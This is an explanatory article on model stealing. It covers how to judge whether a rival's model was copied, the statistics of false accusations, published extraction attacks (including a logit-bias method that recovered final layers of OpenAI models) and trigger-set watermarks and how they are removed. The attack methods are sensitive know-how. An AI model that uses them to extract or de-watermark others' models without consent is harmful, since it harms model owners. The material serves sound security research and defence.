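# Model Stealing and Model Plagiarism: Deciding Whether a Competitor's Model Was Copied

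## What a claim of copying has to establish

Model stealing means deriving a machine-learning model from another party's model without that party's consent, according to *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, a set of lecture slides by the computer-security researcher Asokan. Model plagiarism means presenting such a model as one's own work. Copying is attractive because it avoids most of the costs of building a model from scratch, which include gathering and labeling data, paying people who know how to train on it, and buying or renting a great deal of computing power.

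A model consists of an architecture, which is the layout of its calculations, and weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of weights. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run, alter or sell the model.

Many companies therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell answers. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) call this machine learning as a service in their survey of model stealing, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*. The customer pays per query and sees the output, but not the architecture or weights. An image classifier may return only a label ("school bus") or a probability for every possible label. A language model returns text, produced one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and some services also return probabilities. OpenAI's developer guide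 *Using logprobs* (2023) shows how to get the probability of each token in a reply and up to five of the most likely tokens at each position.

Probabilities reveal more about a model than labels or text do, which helps both copiers and anyone testing for a copy. Withholding them only partly protects the model. Oliynyk and colleagues report that labels alone were sometimes enough to build a copy that behaved almost identically. A tester who receives only text can also estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt many times. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 answers per prompt from a language model in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, and their estimates ranked the test passages in nearly the same order as the true probabilities did (a rank correlation of 0.92).

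### Three possible histories

Suppose a rival releases a model that behaves much like the owner's. This suspect model may be a derivative, a surrogate or independent. It is a derivative if the rival obtained the owner's weights, through a break-in, an insider or a public download, and used them with or without changes. It is a surrogate if the rival never had the weights but queried the owner's model and trained another model to reproduce its answers. It is independent if the rival used neither the owner's weights nor the answers, even if it built the model for the same task and from similar data.

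Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) point out in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* that an independent model is trained to match the correct answers, whereas a surrogate is trained to match the answers of the owner's model, including its mistakes. A surrogate's weights can be very different from the original's. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, copying a model by querying it typically produces a different model that performs about as well on the task.

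Researchers draw these boundaries in different places, so a reader has to check which kinds of copying a result covers. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts both exact copies and surrogates as stolen. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines a derived model as one made by transforming the source model, for example by fine-tuning or merging, and tests its method on such models. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), which concerns image generators, leaves retraining from scratch out of its threat model and treats distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as a boundary case. A method that works on derived models may not work on surrogates, so a negative result from a test for inherited weights does not clear a rival accused of training on the outputs of the owner's model.

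A single model can also draw on models from two different owners. The Chinese company DeepSeek made a series of small models by taking published weights from the Qwen and Llama families and training them further on the outputs of its own large model, R1. Each small model is a derivative of a Qwen or Llama model, while its reasoning style comes from R1. A claim of copying therefore has to specify which model the rival allegedly copied and how.

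Both owners and copiers commonly modify a model's weights in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) made three passes through 6,000 examples in its robustness tests. Continued training, or continued pretraining, uses a large body of general text and can change the weights much more. Pruning deletes the weights or whole components that contribute least. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, commonly eight or four, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, in a chosen ratio. A rival can also leave the weights alone and change the system around them, for instance by adding hidden instructions or a document search. Yang and colleagues include both among the disguises that a test should withstand.

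None of this is suspicious in itself, and most people who build on a published model do so openly. Hugging Face's public model repository records a model's relation to its base as "adapter" (a small set of extra weights that leaves the base unchanged), "merge", "quantized" or "finetune", according to the company's *Hub documentation*. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* analysed 1.86 million models on the site and found large family trees of models derived in these ways.

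### Who can see what

A dispute involves an owner, a suspect, and a judge, who may be a court or a technical expert. The owner becomes the accuser when it makes a claim. It has its own model's weights and training records, as well as account logs that show which customer sent which queries and when. It usually has query-only access to the suspect model, which means it can send inputs and read outputs like any other customer. The suspect holds the weights and training records that would often settle the matter, but both a guilty suspect and an innocent one with trade secrets have good reason to keep them private.

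Proposals differ in how much access the judge has to the models. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the judge only needs to query the suspect model, and the suspect need not know about the test. *Membership is Ownership* instead gives the weights of both models to the verifier, a "copyright judge or court". This is far more access, and someone has to compel the suspect to hand over the weights unless they are already public or the suspect cooperates.

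### Four separate questions

Accusations of copying tend to run four questions together. Different evidence bears on each, and different parties hold it.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rival take the owner's outputs? | Account logs, payment and network records | The owner |
| Did the rival train on them? | The rival's training data and records; traces in the suspect model's answers | The rival; in part, anyone who can query the suspect model |
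| Did the suspect model inherit the owner's weights? | A comparison of the two sets of weights; less directly, query tests | Both parties between them; everyone, if both models are public |
| Was any of this forbidden? | Contracts, licences and statutes | The parties and the court |

Answering yes to one question does not establish the answer to the next. Logs of a million queries from one customer show that the customer took outputs, but it may have wanted them for a product or an evaluation. A developer can also train on a chatbot's outputs without having queried it, because people post chatbot answers on the web and a developer that collects web text will pick up some of them. A company that downloads published weights can build a derivative without sending the owner any queries.

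Permission is also a separate matter. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that Meta's terms for its Llama 3 models require anyone who uses them in a product to acknowledge that it is "Built with Meta Llama 3". A complaint against a company that omitted this acknowledgement would have to prove that its product uses inherited weights, but the breach would be the omission. Asokan suggests that model owners could even come to want a business in letting others derive models from their own, and points to OpenAI's distillation service.

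### Missed copies and false accusations

Most technical tests produce a score, such as the share of secret test inputs on which the suspect model gives the answer the owner expects. Somebody has to set the decision threshold, which is how high the score must be for the model to be judged a copy. Too high a threshold causes the judge to miss real copies, while too low a threshold leads to false accusations, in which the judge declares an independent model a copy.

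Liu and colleagues compare several ways of choosing the threshold. Suppose independent models agree with the owner's on 10 to 30% of the test inputs, and known surrogates agree on 70 to 95%. A judge could train some independent models and use their highest score, 30%, as the threshold. Few copies would escape, but the next independent model might well score 31% and be wrongly judged a copy. A judge could instead use the lowest score among the surrogates, 70%, which protects the innocent but lets a copier escape by slightly reducing the agreement. Averaging over both groups puts the threshold near 50%, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible choice in practice. A threshold can avoid both errors only if the two groups' scores don't overlap, and a copier will try to make them overlap.

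Other tests report a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the suspect model is independent. With a p-value of 0.01, an independent model would produce such a result one time in a hundred. The chance that the suspect is independent also depends on how common copies are among the models under test, so it can differ greatly from 1%.

If an owner searches the whole market by testing 200 models, 4 of which are copies, with a test that catches 95% of copies and wrongly flags 2% of independent models, it will flag on average 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 copies and 0.02 × 196 ≈ 3.9 independent models. About half of the flagged models are then not copies. To bring that share down to one in twenty, the test would need a false-flag rate of about 0.1%. If 100 of the 200 models were copies, the original test would flag on average 95 copies and only 2 independent models. An owner that tests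 a single rival because an employee left for it with a hard drive is closer to this second case.

Published query tests fall short of that. Yang and colleagues set the false-flag rate at 3% and measured how many derivatives each method caught. Their own method caught between 54% and 100%, depending on the source model, and the other query-only methods they compared caught between 33% and 76%. Applied to the 200 models above, their method would flag about 5.9 innocent models and 2.2 to 4 copies, so 60 to 73% of the flags would be wrong. That is accurate enough for deciding whom to investigate, but not for much more. *Stemma* (2026), which presents another test of this kind, warns that false positives can do legal and reputational harm, and advises against using its scores as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

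A second test would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. In the example, requiring both tests to flag a model would leave about 3.6 copies and 0.08 innocent models flagged. But two tests that both measure resemblance are likely to wrongly flag the same innocent models, because some models resemble the owner's for reasons other than copying.

### Why similar behaviour proves little

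Shared mistakes are weaker evidence of copying when two models learned from the same material, and developers of language models draw on much the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. When two leading rivals are both wrong, they will therefore agree more often than two mediocre models would, even if neither copied the other.

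Models from different companies can also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions about future events to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping web data, similar training on human feedback and a common type of architecture as causes, though some of the models had probably seen the outcomes of some questions in training.

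Access to a model's internals is not always enough to establish copying, because unrelated models can also resemble each other internally. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared the internal activity of unrelated models on a common similarity scale and found scores from 0.61 to 0.80, with an average of 0.69. Untrained versions averaged 0.46. Architecture alone seems to account for a good part of the resemblance, and training on similar material for much of the rest.

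The most direct evidence comes from models whose origins are documented. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave 32 models 250 short prompts and measured how much each pair overlapped in the tokens they ranked most likely to come next. Pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.22, fine-tuned models and their bases averaged 0.39, and models that shared training data but no weights averaged 0.48. Correcting for shared vocabulary nearly closed the gap between the last two groups (0.35 against 0.33). Each of those groups had only three pairs, and the fine-tuned models were DeepSeek's heavily retrained ones. An ordinary chat version of one Qwen model scored 0.81 against its base, well above any pair that shared only data. A very high score therefore points towards inheritance, but a middling score fits a heavily modified derivative and an independent model trained on the same text about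 equally well.

Kuditipudi and colleagues show how shared training data can produce a false accusation of copying with strong statistical support. They took two models from the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI had trained in separate runs on two versions of the same text collection. An existing test of output similarity gave this independent pair a score of 0.798, higher than the 0.771 it gave one of the two models and a real fine-tune of it. The test judges a suspect against a set of reference models, which here scored between 0.49 and 0.65, so the independent pair received a p-value of about 0.00001. The calculation was correct, but the reference models came from other developers and had different training data, so their scores did not measure how similar two independent models become when they learn from nearly the same text.

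An accuser who relies on similarity therefore needs reference models that share the suspect's task, data and type of architecture, and these may not exist for a commercial model with secret training data. The accuser can instead look for evidence that those shared causes cannot produce. Kuditipudi and colleagues use the random order of the examples in the owner's training run. An independent developer that trained on the same examples would still have shuffled them differently, so its model should show no correlation with the owner's order beyond chance.

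## From 2005: copying a model by asking it questions

Early work on recovering a model's weights from its answers was aimed at evading spam filters, not copying models. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how a spammer could get past a filter by sending test emails to an account behind it and watching which ones arrived. The filters were linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight, add up the results and flag the input if the total exceeds a threshold.

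The attacker sees only the verdict, but this is enough when features can take any value. It starts with one flagged input and one accepted input, and changes the first input's features to match the second's, one at a time, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. The attacker adjusts that feature until the input is almost exactly on the threshold, then changes it by a known amount to move the input away from the threshold. For every other feature, it measures how much that feature has to change to flip the verdict again. A feature with a large weight needs only a small change, so the attacker can calculate the relative weights from these measurements.

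Spam filters are harder targets because a word is either in an email or not. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding which of these yes-or-no features matter can be intractable, so their spammer settled for a message that got through with few changes. They simulated the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Using a list of 1,000 common words, the typical attack took about 25,000 queries against one filter and 10,000 against the other. It gave the spammer only partial knowledge of the filter.

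### Solving for the weights

By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML were all selling predictions from customers' models, and their services returned a precise probability with each label. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that the probabilities made copying far cheaper. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its total into a probability:

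p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of d input features, w is the list of their weights, w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight, and b is a constant. Rearranging gives (1 − p)/p = e^−(w·x + b), and taking logarithms gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The copier chose x and the service returned p, so each query gives a linear equation whose only unknowns are the d weights and b. With d + 1 queries, the copier can solve for all the unknowns, provided that no equation follows from the others.

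Suppose a model has two features. The input (0,0) returns 0.5, and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so b = 0. The input (1,0) returns 0.731, and ln(0.731/0.269) = 1, so the first weight is 1. The input (0,1) returns 0.269, so the second weight is −1. The copier now has the whole model, w = (1, −1) and b = 0, and can calculate without another query that the input (3,1) would return 0.881. If the copier had sent (2,0) instead of (0,1), it would have learned nothing about the second weight.

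In local tests on models with two classes, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices. The copies gave the same label as the original on every input tested. The number of queries depends on how many weights the model has, not on how much data it was trained on, so a model trained on an expensive dataset costs no more to copy than any other model of its size.

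They then attacked two live services, using models in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. On Amazon, they copied a model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries costing 7 cents, and one that predicted people's income with 1,485 queries costing 15 cents. On BigML, they copied a decision tree for credit risk with 1,150 queries in under 11 minutes. A decision tree sends each input through a series of tests to an end point with a label and a confidence score, so there are no equations to solve. But few end points share a score, so the copier can usually tell from the score which one an input reached. If the score stays the same for sizes between 40 and 60 and changes outside that range, the tree must test for size at 40 and at 60.

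Withholding the probabilities meant the attack needed more queries, but didn't stop it. Lowd and Meek's method still recovered the two-class linear models from labels alone, with about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with probabilities. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places made no difference to equation-solving. Small neural networks were harder to copy. With probabilities, 11,125 queries were enough to copy a network with 2,225 weights almost perfectly. With labels only, copies of such networks matched the originals on about 99% of test inputs after an average of 108,200 queries, and Tramèr and colleagues were unsure that going further would save a copier any money.

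### Training a surrogate instead

Equation-solving fails for deep networks. They have millions of weights, the equations are no longer linear, and a solver that looks for an approximate answer can get stuck on a wrong one. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) reports that Tramèr and colleagues' approach did no better than chance in its experiments on image classifiers. Orekondy and colleagues trained a surrogate instead of trying to recover the weights.

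In the attack by Orekondy and colleagues, the copier does not know the owner's architecture or training data, or even what the output classes mean. The copier sends the service images from a public collection, records the probabilities that come back, and trains its own network to return the same probabilities for the same images. The images need not suit the task. A bird classifier shown a car might return 40% tern and 20% finch, and even this absurd answer contains information about how the classifier sorts its inputs. Copies trained on unrelated images performed well, including when their architecture differed from the owner's. Orekondy and colleagues put the cost of a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service at as little as $30.

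*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) retested the attack. According to a later survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), it worked well across different architectures, provided that both sides had built on pre-trained networks. The number of queries needed depends on where the copier gets images. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Knockoff Nets needs thousands of queries, whereas attacks that generate their own images need millions.

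The same approach worked on text. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied models that an owner had fine-tuned from BERT, a published language model, for a particular task. The copier also started from BERT but had none of the owner's training data. It sent the owner's model random strings of words and text from Wikipedia, with scrambled questions where the task required a question.

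| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Owner's model | Surrogate from random words | Surrogate from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer in a passage (overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |

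The Wikipedia surrogate for the first task still scored 91.3% when it was trained on labels instead of probabilities. Pre-training mattered much more. On the third task, a network without BERT's pre-training scored at most 58.9 when trained on the Wikipedia queries, although it reached 79.5 when trained on real questions. The surrogate's ability to process English evidently came from BERT, and it learned only the task from the owner's model.

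Krishna and colleagues also looked for ways to catch such a copier. Nonsense queries are easy to spot in the owner's logs, and a classifier distinguished Wikipedia-based queries from genuine ones about 99% of the time, but a copier with a supply of real questions would avoid this detection. They also had the service deliberately answer 0.1% of queries wrongly and record those answers. On the second task, a surrogate trained for ten passes over the collected answers repeated 87% of the wrong ones, while a surrogate trained on unaltered answers gave them only 3% of the time. The owner can check for these wrong answers only if the copier releases the surrogate, and a copier who expects the check can retrain the surrogate on fresh queries so that it repeats fewer of them.

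### Accuracy, fidelity and equivalence

A copy can be good at the task without being much like the original. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals for a copier. Task accuracy means giving correct answers. Fidelity means giving the same answers as the owner's model, including the wrong ones. Functional equivalence means giving the same output as the owner's model on every possible input. If the owner's classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, a copier who wants accuracy would prefer the answer "husky", while one who wants fidelity needs "wolf". A functionally equivalent model gives "wolf" the same probability as the owner's model does, and also matches it on pictures of random noise. Accuracy is enough to sell a rival product, while fidelity is useful for rehearsing an attack on the owner's model in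 private.

Copies made for accuracy can be very hard to recognise from their ordinary answers. Jagielski and colleagues took a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images and had it label the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, a public collection. A surrogate trained on those labels agreed with the classifier 96.2% of the time, judging by each model's five most likely labels. A network of the same design, trained only on ImageNet's own labels, agreed with it 95.1% of the time, and a difference of about one percentage point is far too small to support an accusation.

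The owner would see 1.3 million queries in the logs in that case, but a copier with plenty of unlabelled images can use far fewer. On a dataset of house numbers, 250 queries, which an ordinary customer could easily send, produced a surrogate that was 95.8% accurate, compared with 97.4% for the owner's model.

A copy made for fidelity leaves more evidence because it shares the owner's model's mistakes. It won't share all of them, because training involves chance in the starting weights, the order of examples, and even how the hardware rounds its sums. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained surrogates of a clothing classifier from the same answers. Agreement with the owner's model on ordinary test images stayed around 93%, even when they used the owner's starting weights and order of examples. On random noise, agreement was between 59 and 66%. A decision threshold of near-perfect agreement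 would therefore miss real surrogates.

Whether a surrogate or an independent model agrees more with the owner's model can depend on the inputs a tester chooses. Krishna and colleagues trained five models on the same question-answering data, changing only the random seed. On real questions, these independent models scored 90.4 out of 100 for agreement with one another, while the best surrogate of comparable size scored 86.6 for agreement with the owner's model. On random words, the independent models scored 41.2, and a surrogate trained on such queries scored 50.5. The two sets of figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that unusual inputs are better than ordinary ones for telling a surrogate from an independent model.

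Training alone cannot achieve functional equivalence, so Jagielski and colleagues went back to calculating the weights. Their method works on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the copier moves the input along a straight line, the output also follows a straight line until a unit switches on or off, where it bends. The copier compares the slopes on either side of the bend in each input direction to find the relative sizes of that unit's weights. After doing this for every unit, the copier can solve for the second layer with ordinary algebra.

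Copying a network with 100,000 weights took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with the original on 2 of 10,000 test images. Such a copy leaves the clearest evidence of the three, because its weights match the owner's except for the order of the units and some rescaling that does not affect the output. But the attack needs raw scores at very high precision, so reducing that precision defeats it. In deeper networks, small errors in the first layer also grow with each later layer. Later work copied somewhat deeper ReLU networks, but none of these methods works on large language models, which take tokens as input, use other kinds of units and are far larger.

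### One layer of a production language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed how to start copying a model from its final layer. Just before choosing a token, a language model summarizes the text so far in a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state. The final layer multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, of which GPT-4 has about 100,000. The scores can therefore vary in far fewer ways than their number suggests. If the hidden state had only two numbers, every set of 100,000 scores would be a mixture of the same two columns of weights, and after two suitable queries the copier could build any later set of scores by combining the first two.

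The copier can thus find the length of the hidden state by counting how many random prompts it takes before the answers stop containing anything new. For Pythia-1.4B, a published model whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers, this took about 2,048 prompts. The same answers give the final layer's weights, but mixed together by an unknown transformation that no number of queries can fully undo.

No commercial service returned all the scores. OpenAI's service returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. A copier could boost any four tokens enough to bring them into the top five alongside the model's usual first choice, then subtract the boost to get their original scores relative to that first choice. The copier could work through the whole vocabulary this way, four tokens at a time.

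With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of two of its smaller models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. OpenAI confirmed their finding that the models' hidden states had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. The researchers spent $200 and $800 on two versions of GPT-3.5, recovering only the lengths of their hidden states, which they did not publish. They estimated that recovering the full final layers of these versions would have cost about $2,000 and $8,000.

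OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had proposed several defences, including removing logit bias, refusing requests that combine it with log probabilities, and adding noise to the scores. Refusing the combination makes the attack about ten times as expensive but does not stop it, because a copier who sees only the chosen token can still raise another token's score until the model switches to it, much as Lowd and Meek's attacker searched for a filter's threshold. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the final layer.

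All these prices and query counts are out of date. Ada and babbage have been retired, and the figures for Amazon and BigML are a decade old. Recent extraction research often does not test commercial services. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, still uses Knockoff Nets and Tramèr and colleagues' approach, against models trained for the purpose, and trains its surrogates on data from the same source as the owner's. Such results do not show how much a customer could extract from a commercial service in 2026.

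A rival that wants a capable language model may not be mainly interested in another model's weights. Carlini and colleagues left open whether recovering weights is any more dangerous to owners than distillation, which needs only the model's answers. In 2026, AI companies accused rivals of distillation, alleging that they had trained on text generated by the companies' models and collected in part through disguised accounts.

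## From 2017: secret marks planted in the owner's model

An owner that expects its model to be copied can prepare evidence by putting a secret mark, called a watermark, into the model before releasing it. In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed two ways to do this. One writes a message into the model's weights, and the owner needs the suspect model's weights to read it. The other trains the model to give odd answers to secret inputs, and the owner can check for those answers just by querying the suspect model.

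### A message in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid 256 bits (ones and zeros) in one layer of an image classifier. They averaged the layer's weights over its filters, so that reordering the filters would make no difference, and got a list of M numbers, w₁ to w_M. The owner's secret key is a table X of random numbers with one row for each bit. To read bit j, the owner multiplies every weight by the matching number in row j and adds up the results:

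s_j = X_j1·w₁ + X_j2·w₂ + … + X_jM·w_M

The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.

The owner writes the message by training the model on its usual task with an added penalty for every sum that has the wrong sign. Suppose the weights are 0.3 and −0.1 and the row is (1, 2). The sum is 0.1, so the bit is 1. If the bit should be 0, training might move the weights to 0.28 and −0.15, which makes the sum −0.02. A large network can do its task about equally well with many different sets of weights, so training can usually reach one that also encodes the message. The marked classifier misclassified 7.97% of test images, and an unmarked one misclassified 8.04%. Writing the message into a finished model without further training on the task raised the error to 10.57% in the first setting that got every bit right.

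In an independent model, each bit matches by chance half the time, but only if the owner fixed the key before seeing that model's weights. An accuser who already had the weights could reverse the signs in every row of the key that gave the wrong bit, and so "find" any message in any model.

All 256 bits of the message survived fine-tuning, and also the pruning of 65% of the layer's weights. Pruning 80% changed two bits. Writing a second 256-bit message over the first flipped 30.9% of the original bits in the smallest layer tested and 0.4% in the largest. Even the worst of these results leaves about 177 bits correct, six standard deviations above the 128 expected by chance. Tianhao Wang and Florian Kerschbaum later removed the mark with a more careful attack, detecting it from the statistical distribution of the weights and then overwriting it, according to *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based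 Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019).

A message embedded in a model's weights does not help the owner identify a surrogate, which has its own weights, or a derivative whose weights the owner cannot obtain.

### Secret inputs with planted answers

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, put the mark in the model's behaviour. They borrowed the idea from backdoor attacks, in which someone secretly trains a model to give chosen wrong answers to particular inputs. The model's owner collects 100 abstract images unrelated to the model's task and gives each one a random label, such as "automobile" for a swirl of colours. These images and labels are the trigger set.

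The owner plants the set by mixing a few triggers into every training batch until the model memorises them. Adi and colleagues added two triggers to each batch of 100 ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the marked model gave the planted label for all 100 triggers. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 93.8%, compared with 93.4% for an unmarked model.

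Before releasing the model, the owner commits to the trigger set by publishing a short code for each trigger and label on a dated public record. Each code is computed from the trigger or label and a random number. Nobody can work out the trigger from the code, and the owner cannot later find a different trigger that produces the same code. If the suspect model appeared after that date, the owner cannot have fitted the triggers to it.

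In a dispute, the owner gives the triggers, labels and random numbers to a judge, who makes three checks:

1. The planted labels are wrong, so a model that was merely good at the task would not give them.
2. The triggers and labels produce the published codes.
3. The suspect model gives the planted label for nearly all the triggers.

The check exposes the triggers, and a suspect that learns them can retrain its model to answer them differently. Adi and colleagues therefore assume an honest judge who keeps the triggers secret. Without such a judge, the owner can plant several sets of triggers and reveal one per dispute, although planting too many lowers the model's accuracy. They also outline a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the evidence, but leave a practical version to future work.

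Jialong Zhang and colleagues at IBM published a similar design the same year. VentureBeat's *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage* stressed that the owner could check another company's service through ordinary queries. The IBM team tried three kinds of trigger: training images with a logo or piece of text added, training images with a fixed pattern of noise, and unrelated images. With logos and noise, every trigger gets the same planted label.

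In Adi and colleagues' tests, marks planted during the original training survived four kinds of fine-tuning almost unchanged, while marks added to a finished model faded badly when fine-tuning replaced the output layer and updated all the other layers. This difference also helps in a dispute over who marked the model first. When a simulated thief added a second trigger set to a marked model, further fine-tuning weakened the thief's mark and left the owner's in place.

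The mark also partly survived retraining for a different task. A CIFAR-10 model retrained on another photograph collection still gave 72% of the planted answers. A model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes gave 24% after retraining on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance. Because a new task may have new labels, Adi and colleagues ran this check by replacing the model's new output layer with the original one, which an owner who can only query the suspect model cannot do.

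### How many matches are enough

Suppose a judge sends 100 triggers to a suspect model with ten classes, and the owner drew each label at random. Whatever answer an independent model gives, it has a one in ten chance of being the planted one. The model should match about 10 triggers, with a standard deviation of 3. The chance of 30 or more matches is

P(30 or more) = Σ C(100, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(100−k), for k from 30 to 100

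where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k triggers match. This comes to about 0.000000024, or 2.4 in a hundred million. A threshold of 30 would therefore almost never lead to a false accusation, and it would still catch a derivative that had lost two thirds of its planted answers.

With a lower threshold of 20 matches, an independent model would be wrongly flagged about one time in 500, so an owner that tested 200 independent models would have about a one in three chance of wrongly flagging at least one. A patent text on uspto.report describes the same kind of mark and attributes a remote service to the owner when a response includes "any of" the planted labels. With ten classes, a single match is very weak evidence of copying.

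The calculation depends on the owner having chosen the labels at random, separately for each trigger and without regard to how any model answers. An independent model is then expected to match about 10, even if it calls every abstract image a frog or learned from the same photographs as the owner's model. Random labels therefore avoid the problem of shared mistakes. As expected, Adi and colleagues' unmarked models matched 7% of triggers with ten classes and 1% with a hundred.

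A set of noise-marked images that all have the planted label "frog" does not meet this condition. If an independent model happens to classify the noise as a frog, it may match on nearly every trigger, so the judge has to measure how often unmarked models give the planted answer. Lounici, Njeh and colleagues, in *Preventing Watermark Forging Attacks in a MLaaS Environment*, use the same formula with a measured rate, which is how often two models give the same output on random inputs. If the true rate is 20% instead of 10%, an independent model reaches 30 matches about 1.1% of the time, more than 400,000 times as often as it would at 10%. An accuser can also break the assumption on purpose by choosing triggers that other models will answer in the same way.

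### Why a surrogate loses the mark

A trigger set works against derivatives because they start from weights that have memorised it. A surrogate learns only from the answers its maker collects, and ordinary queries never include the triggers.

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a model that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1. The model outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ is more than 1, and 0 otherwise. As a secret mark, the owner makes the model also output 1 whenever x₂ is −1, a value that no real input has. A copier who doesn't know about the mark queries the model with ordinary inputs and trains a surrogate on the results. The surrogate learns to output 1 when 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ is more than 1, which is nearly the correct rule. But its units turn negative inputs into zero, so when x₂ is −1 the sum is at most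 0.96, and the surrogate outputs 0 instead of the 1 that would reveal the copying.

Larger networks also tend to learn the mark separately from the task. Jia and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits and planted triggers with a white square in the corner. The triggers activated different units than ordinary digits did, and fewer of them.

Shafieinejad and colleagues tested how much of a mark survives copying. They planted logo, noise and abstract-image triggers in classifiers for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs, and the marked models gave nearly all the planted answers. The copier, who knew nothing about the triggers, labelled other images from the same collections by querying the marked model, then used them to train a surrogate from random starting weights.

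| Type of trigger | Planted answers kept by surrogate, digits | Planted answers kept by surrogate, photographs | Time to train the marked photograph model | Time to remove the mark from it, given the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo or text | 9.6% | 8.1% | 166 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Noise | 8.5% | 3.4% | 178 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Abstract images | 8.6% | 20% | 112 minutes | 33 minutes |

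Five of the six surrogates gave the planted answers no more often than guessing among ten classes would. The sixth gave the planted answers for 20 of 100 abstract images. If the planted labels were random, an independent model would match at least that many about one time in 500, so some of the mark may have survived, but too little to support an accusation on its own. The surrogates were at most 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the marked models on digits and at most 3.7 points less accurate on photographs.

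The copier needed only 20,000 to 30,000 queries for a network with more than a million weights. Zhang and colleagues had expected far more, based on the queries per weight in Tramèr and colleagues' attacks.

The last column of the table concerns a rival that has the weights and wants to remove the mark. Shafieinejad and colleagues first trained the model with a penalty on large weights until it forgot the triggers, then fine-tuned it to recover the lost accuracy. A mark planted from the start is therefore easier to remove than Adi and colleagues' tests suggested. Those tests used the kind of fine-tuning that an ordinary user might do, and a rival trying to destroy a mark has better methods.

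A rival may even be able to tell whether a model has a mark to remove. Shafieinejad and colleagues trained a detector on 294 digit classifiers, some with logo marks and some without, and it correctly sorted all 33 other models they tested. To build such a detector, the rival would have to train hundreds of its own models, which takes little compute for digit classifiers but a great deal for large models.

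### Tying the mark to the task, or to the answers

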